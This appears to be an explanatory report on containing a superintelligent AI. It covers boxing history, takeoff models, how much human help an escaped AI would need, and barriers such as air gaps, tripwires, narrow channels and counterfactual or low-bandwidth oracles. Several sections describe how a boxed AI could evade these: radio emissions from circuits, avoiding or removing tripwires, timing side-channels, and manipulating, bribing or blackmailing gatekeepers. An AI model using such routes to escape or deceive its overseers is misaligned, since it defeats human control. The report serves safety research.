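# Containing a superintelligent AI, and what an escaped one could do without broad human help

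## The two questions and the ideas behind them

AI containment, or boxing, means using physical, electronic and procedural barriers to limit what an AI can learn about the world and do to it. Running a program on a computer with no internet connection is a mild form of containment. Most writing on the subject concerns a much harder case, in which an AI improves its own design until it is far more capable than the people who built it. The question is whether those people could still contain it.

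If a superintelligent AI could escape containment, a second question is how far it could extend its science and technology without the willing help of large numbers of people. It may know how to make better computers, new medicines or new weapons, but at present making them requires the work of miners, machinists, lab technicians, truck drivers and the people who keep the power on.

The less an escaped AI needs from people, the more containment has to achieve. If the AI needs the continuing work of millions, its escape begins a long contest in which people may discover it, stop working for it and cut off its supplies. Barriers that only delay or reveal an escape would then be very useful. If it needs nobody, or just a few deceived people with a laboratory, the barriers are the last line of defence and have to hold every time. Someone can still be pessimistic about one question and optimistic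 about the other. They might think that no box would hold a very capable AI, but that the AI would take decades to achieve much after escaping.

### Superintelligence and how it might arise

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in almost every field, including creative scientific work, wisdom and social skills. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. The definition has hardly changed since. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Because Bostrom includes social skills, a superintelligence would by definition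 be better than any human at persuasion, which matters if a human decides whether to let it out. But the definition covers only intellect, so a machine could meet it without controlling any money, robots or factories.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described two ways a mind could exceed ours. A "weakly superhuman" mind would be roughly human but run much faster, while "strong superhumanity" would be a difference in the quality of thought. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thinking.

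The usual account of how a superintelligent AI would come about starts with a seed AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a post to an internet mailing list, says he invented the term, and defines a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create what he calls "rapid infrastructure". By this he means molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. An AI with such machines would have its own industry, so the idea of a seed AI included, almost from the start, an optimistic view of what an AI could do without human help.

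The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, follow Bostrom in allowing for a seed that is worse than humans at most things but particularly good at programming and AI research. They also extend the term to AIs that improve their hardware, and they count a software copy of a scanned human brain as another possible seed.

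The runaway that is supposed to follow is called an intelligence explosion, an idea that comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and spending more to reach the level of a baby, then of a "baby Newton". The machine would then be taught how it was built and asked to design a larger and more economical one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), his better-known statement of the idea, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to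 keep it under control".

*Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with Bostrom's later book, describes a version in which each cycle of improvement is faster than the one before and the whole process takes weeks or hours. If the first redesign took a year and every later one took half as long as the one before, the AI would get through any number of redesigns within two years. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, the cycles might lengthen instead, and the growth would spread over decades or stall. Barrett and Baum use the common terms "hard takeoff" for growth that leaves people no opportunity to intervene and "soft takeoff" for growth slow enough that they can step in along the way. In a hard takeoff, people would have only the barriers already in place when it began.

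### Containment and escape

LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of this discussion, describes boxing as isolating a powerful AI except for limited communication with a human liaison. A liaison who has the power to release the AI is called its gatekeeper. An oracle is an AI built or confined so that it only answers questions. A tripwire is a hidden test that shuts an AI down when it does something forbidden, such as trying to access a network connection it has no reason to use.

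Barrett and Baum use "containment" more broadly, for anything that keeps an AI from gaining an overwhelming advantage over humanity, including other AIs that police it. They use "confinement" for restrictions within the AI system itself, such as a metal box that blocks its radio signals. This is close to what most writers mean by boxing.

Barrett and Baum note that confinement can apply to the seed AI, to the improving AIs that succeed it, or to the superintelligence at the end. Confining the seed is easier, because the people who build its box can study the AI inside, try out their own attacks and repair what fails. A box for what the seed becomes has to hold an AI that its builders have never met and that is better than they are at finding flaws. This report uses "post-seed containment", which is not a standard term in the literature, for containment that must hold after the AI has outgrown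 its builders. Another option is to stop the seed from growing. Barrett and Baum call such measures takeoff limits, and if they work, post-seed containment is unnecessary.

An AI has escaped when it runs or acts outside the limits its operators set and they can no longer stop it at will. An AI that sends one forbidden email has broken a rule, but it has not escaped if its operators can still switch it off. The obvious way for an AI to escape is to copy itself elsewhere. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) warn that even testing a machine of human-level intelligence may be unsafe, because some goals would give it a reason to copy itself onto the internet, tamper with its test environment or try to influence its developers and operators.

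Escapes also differ in how hard they are to reverse. Gruetzemacher (2026) classifies incidents in which people lose control of an AI, and separates those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be impossible. Which kind an escape becomes depends partly on how much the AI needs from others. An AI that runs on rented servers and pays people to do tasks for it can lose both the servers and the people.

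### Escape as one link in a chain

Barrett and Baum use a fault tree to map how a self-improving AI could lead to a global catastrophe. A fault tree, which engineers also use for nuclear power plants, starts with the disaster and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to occur.

Three of them concern capability. Superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible, someone must build a seed AI, and containment must fail. If all three hold, the superintelligence has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. The other three concern what the AI does with its lead. Humans must fail to make its goals safe, the AI must not make them safe itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on them.

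Barrett and Baum don't assign probabilities to the six conditions. The chance of catastrophe is the chance of the first condition, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on through the sixth. Halving any one of these chances therefore halves the total if the others stay the same.

The containment condition requires both takeoff limits and containment of the resulting superintelligence to fail. (One sentence in the paper joins the two with "or", but the next sentence and the logic of the case require "and".) Containment can fail because the AI escapes or because nobody tried to contain it. Developers might not try because they lack the means, think containment is useless, or want their AI to win.

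The tree has no step between escaping and dominating the world. Barrett and Baum define containment by its result, so an AI that has beaten containment has a decisive advantage by definition. The diagram has no box for the laboratories, factories and workers that an escaped AI might need to turn its intelligence into power. Barrett and Baum do say that society could take measures outside the AI itself, and that they have not modelled these as interventions.

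The question about human help in effect adds a seventh condition, that an escaped AI can get the physical means to gain its advantage. If it is nearly certain to get them, the condition makes almost no difference and people have to rely on containment. If getting them is difficult, that difficulty gives people a further defence that they did not have to build.

The debate also assumes that the AI has aims its makers would reject. In Barrett and Baum's terms, attempts to make its goals safe have failed, and the AI has not corrected those goals itself. Whether that would happen is a separate dispute, which people on both sides of the containment argument generally leave out. Deterrence is harder to leave out, because an AI that still depends on human workers has something to lose. Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's view that nothing could deter a superintelligence that already has a decisive advantage.

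### How much help is "help"?

Claims that an escaped AI would or would not "need people" can mean several things. Four levels cover most of them.

| Level of help | Who keeps working for the AI | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody; machines do all the work, including repairs and power supply | Not applicable |
| Narrow human help | A few people whom the AI hires, deceives, coerces or wins over | Anything from nothing to the whole plan |
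| Broad cooperation, unknowing | Large numbers of people across the economy | Not whom their work serves |
| Broad cooperation, knowing | Large numbers of people across the economy | Whom they serve, and they agree to it |

The scale measures the continuing human work an AI would need. Existing textbooks, machine tools and a warehouse full of chips don't count, because an AI could use them without further help, at least until something wore out. The top row is therefore very demanding. It describes a self-sufficient AI, one whose machinery could maintain and multiply itself if every human died.

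Cases are easy to put in the wrong row. A program hiding on stolen servers may never contact anyone, yet it relies on the people who run the power stations and replace failed disks, so it belongs in the third row, not the first. The same goes for an AI whose only accomplice is one technician with a laboratory. The technician is narrow help, but orders reagents, glassware and spare parts from ordinary suppliers. Those suppliers depend on a great many people who have no idea what they are contributing to. Two writers can agree on all the facts of such a case and still disagree about whether the AI needed "one person" or "the economy".

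The difference between the third and fourth rows appears when people find out they are working for the AI. Workers who don't know whom they serve can't refuse, so their numbers alone give humanity no power over the AI. They would have to learn the truth, and be able to stop working, while it still needed them. An AI may also move up the table over time, starting out dependent on millions of unknowing people and building machines to replace them, so its needs when it escapes may not be a good guide to its needs ten years later.

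### From Good to Bostrom

Good's paper appeared in 1965. Luke Muehlhauser traces its beginnings to a paper Good wrote in 1959 in his history of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology, proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that superhuman machines be confined so that people could use their results safely. Vinge, who thought confinement impractical, presented his paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

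The Extropians mailing list had started in 1991 and drew transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed human limits. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, and an open discussion followed on the list from 6 to 20 September. On its second day, in *SITE: Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky announced a long essay replying to several of the commentators. His post on seed AI came in November 1999.

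The following dates come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list on superintelligent AI and related subjects, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July. The two lists had close ties. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), which announced SL4's first online chat, Yudkowsky thanks the Extropy Institute for the use of its server. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009.

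Academic papers on containment appeared in 2012. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote about oracles, and Roman Yampolskiy wrote about confinement. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

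## The case for barriers: isolation, narrow channels and limited resources

Defenders of containment argue that an AI runs on machines that people own, that those people decide what goes in and out, and that an AI under severe restrictions could still be very valuable. Few of them have claimed that a box would hold a superintelligence for ever. If their argument is right, a society that isn't ready to release a superintelligence can still build and use one.

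### Using the results without releasing the machine

The case for barriers usually starts with Drexler's 1986 proposal to confine superhuman machines and use their results. In Vinge's summary (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993), the confinement could be physical or a set of rules, and people would examine the results before using them.

The best-developed design in *Engines of Creation* is a laboratory for assemblers, the molecular machines that Drexler expected to build things atom by atom. The laboratory is a computer accessory the size of a thumb. Its central workspace is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a small demolition charge surround the workspace. If anyone punctures the outside, or anything inside starts to get out, the sensors set off the charge and the contents burn. Researchers work the assemblers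 from a computer and take away only information. After a public review of a design's safety, machines outside the laboratory build it. These machines can make only what their programs specify.

The physical argument for barriers is sound, taken by itself. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* points out that a centimetre-thick wall around a device one micron across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. The wall is ten thousand times as thick as the device is wide, so the equivalent for someone two metres tall would be twenty kilometres thick.

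The useful part of this analogy for AI is the sequence, in which the invention happens inside, people inspect it, and something other than the inventor builds it. The rest is weaker. Drexler thought replicating assemblers would be easy to contain because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. He thought keeping them from thieves would be much harder because thieves are intelligent, and he wrote that "no fixed wall" would hold against organized malice on a large scale. A superintelligence that wanted to leave would be more like the thieves than the assemblers.

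The sealed laboratory also lets information out freely, because a design for a dangerous assembler does nothing until someone builds it. An AI's output, however, can do harm as soon as someone reads a persuasive argument or runs malicious code. A box for an AI therefore has to restrict information as well as matter, and the reviewers have to find the danger in designs they may not fully understand.

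Drexler had two ideas that bear on the reviewers' problem. He separated "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with human minds, and suspected that an automated engineer might be easier to build than a machine that could pass for human in conversation. An engineer that knew nothing about people would be bad at manipulating its reviewers. But fluent conversation came early, and the AIs that now do engineering learned from enormous quantities of human writing. His other idea was to use intelligent machines to check and balance one another, as branches of government do. That doesn't depend on which kind of AI comes first, but it requires that the machines not side with each other.

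### The same laws of physics

In a mailing-list exchange in October 2000, James Rogers argued for limiting an AI's resources. *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (Fabulich, 2000) quotes and answers him. Rogers had seen no convincing argument that people could not control an AI's growth, since an AI is bound by the same physics and mathematics as people. He argued that if the means of dealing with a powerful AI weren't ready when the first one arrived, its builders should put hard limits on its resources until they were. He thought the AI would still be extraordinarily useful below its full potential. He hoped it would earn enough to start moving people off the Earth, and preferred to be watching from "a very safe distance" before anyone released an unconstrained one.

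A superintelligent AI must obey the laws of nature, and this does rule some things out. It can't compute without power or send a signal without something to carry it. Builders who controlled every wire, every radio wave and every person entering the room would contain it. But the AI is limited by how the machine actually works, which the builders understand only incompletely, so they may overlook a way out that the laws of nature allow.

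Fabulich's main answer was that the AI would talk people into freeing it, which a later section covers. He added that builders could deny the AI all communication, but they would then own "a giant space heater" and might as well switch it off. The case for barriers therefore depends on finding a level of communication that makes the AI worth running without letting it get free.

### Controlling what the AI touches and learns

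The simplest barrier is an air gap, which means running the AI on computers with no network connection, in a locked and shielded room, and letting nobody connect anything else. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, list several weaknesses of this approach, though they favour containment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) Developers may plug something in to get round a technical problem. An AI might also vary its computation so that the circuits emit radio signals, and the shielding that prevents this is mostly military equipment. Even a perfect air gap would not stop an AI from falsifying its test results or tampering with the computer it runs on. They therefore treat the air gap as one barrier among several.

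A second barrier limits what the AI can learn. Data enters over a one-way link, and the researchers choose what to send. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) argues that secrecy should work better here than it usually does in computer security, because ordinary attackers can study a system before they attack it, while a contained AI learns only from what its keepers supply. The keepers can therefore withhold psychology books, security manuals, documentation for the AI's own hardware and personal details about the staff.

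Nobody knows how much information builders would need to withhold. In their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's speculation that a superintelligent mind would learn much of how the world works from very little data. They also cite the contrary view of Dileep George, a founder of the AI company Vicarious, that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. Withholding information also conflicts with another safety method, value learning, in which an AI learns what people want so that it can help them get it. The information that teaches an AI what people want may also teach it how to manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hope that some of this information would teach an AI what people want without teaching it manipulation, but they expect that builders would need other protections as well. Withholding information looks harder now than it did in 2017, because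 developers train the leading models on huge collections of text that include most of what Babcock and colleagues would withhold.

### A world with nothing of ours in it

The philosopher David Chalmers took the control of information furthest. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, describes four routes to machines that could go on becoming more intelligent. Chalmers thought that direct programming and learning would both be hard, and that brain emulation, copying a human brain in software, would not lead to intelligence far beyond ours. He thought the most promising route was simulated evolution, because evolution had already produced intelligence once and a faster, improved version inside a virtual world might produce much more.

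He argued that this was also the safest route. People would create the virtual world and watch it from outside, but put nothing of our world into it. One rule was "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that wakes people from a simulation. An AI that had evolved there would have its own physics and history. It would have no reason to suspect that its world ran on computers or that people were watching, so it could hardly plan to deceive them.

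The strength of such a barrier depends on what is inside the simulation. In the easy version, the AI sees and acts only in the virtual world, but its program runs on an ordinary computer. Babcock and colleagues note that AIs trained to play Atari games were already in a similar setup. A bug in the program could still give the AI a route to the real machine. In the stricter version, the AI's own computations also take place inside the virtual world, so the AI could study its own workings completely and find only more of that world. The barrier would be very strong if someone could prove that a full description of the virtual world reveals nothing significant about ours, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove this.

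Chalmers doubted it too. In the 2010 paper based on his talk, he judged it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence to a virtual world if it wanted to leave. Even an AI that couldn't leave would need to know about our chemistry to design our medicines, and each fact that makes it more useful is also a clue about our world. A virtual world therefore makes more sense for observing how a fairly weak AI behaves than for containing a strong one permanently.

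### Limits on power and memory

Rogers's preferred barrier is a cap on resources, where the owners give the AI a fixed supply of chips and electricity. Drexler's figures for a hypothetical AI in *Engines of Creation* show what a cap could do. He imagines a block of hardware the size of a coffee mug that thinks a million times faster than a person, draws fifteen megawatts and boils three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it does as much design work as a human engineer does in a year.

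If the owners cut its power to a thousandth and its output fell in proportion, it would do a year's engineering in just under three hours. At a millionth of the power, fifteen watts, it would need nearly four months, about the pace of one engineer who never slept. Power levels between these two fit Rogers's claim that a constrained AI would remain extremely useful. A cap also weakens arguments that rely on speed alone to show the AI could escape, such as Vinge's comparison with a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly.

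A power limit does less to restrict the quality of the AI's thought. A seed AI that finds a better algorithm gets more thinking out of the same fifteen watts, and its owners may not notice any change in its electricity use. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who has funded AI safety research, raised another problem in a published exchange with the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn considers an AI that could improve itself but doesn't, because some mechanism limits its resources or its ability to examine itself. He thinks researchers should work on such mechanisms, but calls the arrangement inherently unstable, because it would only take someone connecting, on purpose or through a bug, a simple program that keeps asking the AI for improvements and installs them. Rogers could reply that he wanted the limits only until better defences were ready. His plan still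 depends on the owners keeping those limits while everyone can see how much more the AI would do without them.

Erasing the AI's memory is a different way of keeping it weak. After each test the operators restore the computer to its original state, and the next test begins with an identical copy that knows nothing of the last one. The AI can't study its keepers over months or resume an unfinished escape plan. Babcock and colleagues warn that information might survive in deleted files or in firmware, the low-level software stored in a machine's components. They would therefore never give the AI access to a device whose firmware it could rewrite. A reset AI might also reach the same plan again, since each copy starts out identical. That can help the researchers, who can repeat the run with more instruments attached to see what the AI was doing.

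### Tripwires

In the same exchange, Tallinn asked for work on tripwires, hidden tests that shut down a misbehaving AI. The 2017 guidelines divide them into two kinds. A semantic tripwire responds to what the AI is thinking, such as a plan to deceive its developers, so designing one requires detailed knowledge of how that AI thinks. A technical tripwire responds to events that don't depend on the AI's design, such as code running where it shouldn't or a program altering itself. Babcock and colleagues advised researchers to begin with technical tripwires and suggested adding fake escape routes that set off an alarm when the AI tries them.

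An AI with full control of its own hardware could remove its tripwires, and an AI that could read its entire memory could study them and avoid setting them off. The guidelines address both problems with internal boundaries, which keep the tripwires in a part of the system that the AI can neither alter nor read. They also mention that developers who have had several false alarms may ignore the next one or switch the tripwire off, and internal boundaries don't help with that.

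Tripwires matter mostly because they limit the number of attempts. Suppose an escape plan has one chance in ten thousand of working. An AI that can make ten thousand attempts unnoticed has about a 63% chance of getting out. If the first failure shuts it down, its chance stays at one in ten thousand. This assumes that people notice the failure and don't just restart the AI.

### The arithmetic of a narrow channel

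The last barrier limits how much the AI can say. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information because it has two possible values. Each further bit doubles the number of possible messages, so *n* bits allow 2^*n* messages, and twenty yes-or-no answers allow 2^20, or 1,048,576. A one-megabyte design file contains eight million bits, as many as eight million yes-or-no answers.

| What the AI sends | Bits | Number of possible messages | Time needed at twenty bits a day |
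|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | About a million | One day |
| Twenty answers, each from four options | 40 | About 1.1 trillion | Two days |
| A page of 3,000 characters at eight bits each | 24,000 | A number with about 7,200 digits | Just over three years |
| A one-megabyte design | 8 million | A number with about 2.4 million digits | About 1,100 years |

Compression would shorten the longer transmission times, since text and designs contain a lot of repetition. But even if the AI compressed the design to a tenth of its size, sending it would take more than a century.

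A twenty-bit channel is too narrow to carry a blueprint, a computer virus or a long, moving plea for freedom, so it shuts out many dangers. The limit holds however intelligent the AI is, because twenty bits allow only about a million different messages. None of the other barriers has such a clear guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the length of a message, not what people do with it. If chemists list a million candidate drugs and ask the AI which one to make, twenty bits are enough to pick any of them, including one with a delayed harm that nobody would spot. The AI can't add a poison of its own, but it can choose the most harmful compound on the list. If the question is whether to release the AI, a single bit is enough to answer yes. The safety of a narrow channel thus depends heavily on which questions people ask and whether they can check an answer before they act on it.

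Even one-bit answers add up. Ten teams that each ask twenty questions a day give the AI two hundred bits a day if it can coordinate its answers. That count is right only if nothing gets out except the official answers. If the AI can choose when to reply, and its readers can tell 1,024 different moments apart, the timing adds ten bits to each answer, so twenty answers carry 220 bits instead of twenty. The operators can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but only if they anticipate the problem. Babcock and colleagues mention less obvious channels, such as the pattern of the computer's power use and messages hidden in images.

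The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), which set out to define the confinement problem formally and propose a protocol, or set of rules, for dealing with a confined AI. According to the 2017 guidelines, the paper classifies levels of communication by how much information they share, proposes "safe questions" to put to an AI, and includes a way of communicating that guards against hidden messages. In the protocol's strict form, the AI answers only a small number of yes-or-no questions, and the system securely shuffles the answers before anyone sees them so that their order can't carry a message. Yampolskiy hoped only that the protocol "might delay" the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it.

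Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, write that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would be effective against one that might persuade people to let it out, but would also make it much less useful and much harder to develop. Such a channel would be most useful when people already had the options and the hard part was choosing between them. For example, an AI could pick the most promising of sixteen research programmes with an answer of only four bits.

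### Containers for testing

Bostrom's 2014 book divides ways of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Barriers like these fall under capability control, which includes boxing, tripwires, incentives for the AI to cooperate, and stunting, which limits its abilities or its access to information. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites Bostrom for the view that capability control is at best temporary. Oracles are well suited to these methods. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that oracles are "not particularly safe", but argues that they are strictly safer than general AIs and allow many extra precautions.

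If barriers are temporary, Babcock and colleagues would use the time they provide for testing. Their example is an AI that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players have found bugs in similar games that let them run any code they like, and an AI could use one to set its score to the largest number that fits in four bytes, 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion. If the program that reports the score can hold bigger numbers, the AI has a reason to break into the host computer as well. By then it has broken out twice, gained an enormous reward each time and may be about to discover the internet, although it bears nobody any ill will and its developers thought they were running a routine experiment.

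A container, in their sense, is an addition to the software under an AI that lets researchers run such experiments safely and trust what they see. They give it six requirements:

- It blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend, including radio interference and traces left on a disk.
- It keeps the AI from altering the logs and debugging information that people use to inspect it.
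- It supports reliable checks and tripwires.
- It makes every run repeatable, with all randomness coming from a known starting number.
- It can return the hardware to a clean state after a test.
- It keeps simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another.

No software available in 2016 met all six, though they believed people could build such a container mostly from existing parts. Because any part may have flaws, they would arrange the parts in layers, so that an AI must break the inner layers before it can attack the outer ones. Suppose an AI has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of four layers without setting off an alarm. Its chance of getting through all four is one in ten thousand if the layers fail independently, but one in ten if they all share a single flaw. The 2017 guidelines therefore recommend combining different types of barrier, such as an air gap, a restricted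 programming language and a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), instead of stacking several of one type.

They don't claim that this would hold a superintelligence. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of them could withstand a smarter-than-human attacker. (A later section covers more recent failures.) For a superintelligence, they point to "heavy containment", measures that have strong theoretical backing but are very expensive. These include shuffled yes-or-no answers, a data centre in a very inaccessible place, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

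Light containment, such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, takes about as much effort as using a software library. Medium containment slows the work noticeably but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Babcock and colleagues expect responsible researchers to accept medium containment once they know that they may have a human-level AI. Heavy containment has the best chance of holding a superintelligence, but Babcock's team doesn't expect anyone in a race to use it, because whoever did would fall behind.

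The guidelines present containment as a way to test AIs until they have safer goals, and state that it is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". Those goals could come from value learning or from corrigibility, a design that leads an AI to help its makers correct it, or at least not to resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get both right at the first attempt. A container lets them find their mistakes while the AI is still weak enough to hold. Even light containment would help a group that has no human-level AI and doesn't expect to build one soon. If the group builds one unexpectedly, the container only has to hold it until somebody notices.

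## The case for designs that give the AI no reason to leave

Air gaps, tripwires and narrow channels are meant to stop an AI that wants to get out. Other proposed designs are intended to leave the AI with nothing to gain from escaping. Most of them treat the AI as an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected reward, so a designer who controls the reward can work out whether escaping would ever be the best action.

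### What an oracle might want

The usual starting point is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found considerable difficulties even with this design. Besides physical security and the choice of safe questions, they discuss "utility indifference", which means adjusting the AI's reward so that it is the same whether or not some event happens. The AI then has no reason to cause or prevent the event.

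In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an oracle needs goals, although people new to the idea often assume it doesn't. To answer a hard question, an AI has to decide which information to gather, which methods to try and how to improve its own code, and it can't decide any of this without some standard of success. If the standard is the probability of giving a correct answer, the oracle has a reason to get more computing power, because that raises the probability for almost any hard question. If the standard is the number of correct answers, the oracle does better with easy questions than with hard ones, and Yudkowsky imagined it filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions.

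An oracle in a perfect box could pursue such aims only through its answers, but those may be enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list ways the AI might secure its release, including feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail and answers whose indirect effects eventually free it. They therefore assume, as a worst case, that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would free it, that freedom brings the highest possible reward, and that it is clever enough to find that output.

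### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One way to remove the temptation is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. It then has no reason to manipulate the reader, but it has no reason to be right either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" gets round this with a random draw. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer against it and pays the reward. The formula is

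R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity people ask about and o is the oracle's answer. I_E equals 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average value is highest when the oracle gives its honest expectation of F. One such rule is S = 2oF − o².

Suppose the draw hides one answer in a hundred, and the oracle is asked to forecast a company's profit next year in millions of pounds. If nobody reads the forecast, the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so the honest forecast is 6. Suppose also that a forecast of 20 would somehow lead a reader to release the oracle.

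| Answer | Average score if hidden | Reward if people read it | Overall expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 20 | −160 | 0 | −1.60 |

The manipulative answer works only when people read it, and by then the oracle has already shut down with no reward. When nobody reads it, it is a bad forecast. Making the hidden cases rarer would shrink every figure in the last column by the same factor and leave 6 as the best answer. The oracle still gains when the draw hides its answer, because a hidden answer is worth 36 on average and a visible one is worth nothing. So it must not be able to influence the draw or the automatic scorer.

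A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would have happened if nobody had seen its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed how this differs from forecasting the actual outcome, using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a random draw hid the prediction, the companies made fixed profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the prediction was public, each company's profit was 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction, as if investors had responded to it. The network learned only from the hidden cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones, because publishing a prediction changed the profit. For the company with a fixed profit of 6, publishing the correct prediction of 6 led to an actual profit of 7.8. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would have done better to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction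 would have made the profit 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). That would be a mild case of an oracle changing the world to fit its answer, which a counterfactual oracle has no reason to do.

The design depends on users not asking another oracle the same question when the draw hides an answer. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its forecast will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and an oracle's answer can again influence the outcome being predicted. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, suggested having each oracle assume that all the later answers would be hidden too. Armstrong replied that this makes every forecast depend on a very improbable world, in which the user has probably become very frustrated. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, three in a row will be hidden only once in a million times.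 He preferred to make hiding rarer and forbid asking again.

The users also have to find out the truth when the oracle's answer is hidden from them. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, the answer is informative only if they would test the treatment without having seen the oracle's prediction.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" lets people read every answer, but it can only choose answers from a list they have checked in advance. Like any narrow channel, the list limits what the oracle can communicate. The design also requires the oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together led to its release.

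Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle which of ten companies' shares will do best over the next week. The oracle could get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced amounts in between. But if investors act on the answer, the oracle may do best by naming the company whose shares its answer will push up most. They consider questions like this the worst kind, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Good questions are those whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing.

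An oracle can also be rewarded for answering questions with no obvious right answer. For example, a funder who wants to find the most promising of several research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgment of the results can be entirely subjective, provided the oracle can predict it.

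Splitting a long answer between oracles is risky. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they start the second. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when someone reads it. The design therefore suits problems that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

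### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the most elaborate design, an agent called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the reward is zero for every step that remained in the episode.

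BoMAI maximizes only its reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so taking over the world wouldn't increase it. It does have a reason to keep the operator in the room, because it loses any remaining rewards if he leaves early. Cohen and colleagues therefore put a time limit on each episode. They include an operator because many tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, need a person to judge the result, and they don't count him as a safeguard.

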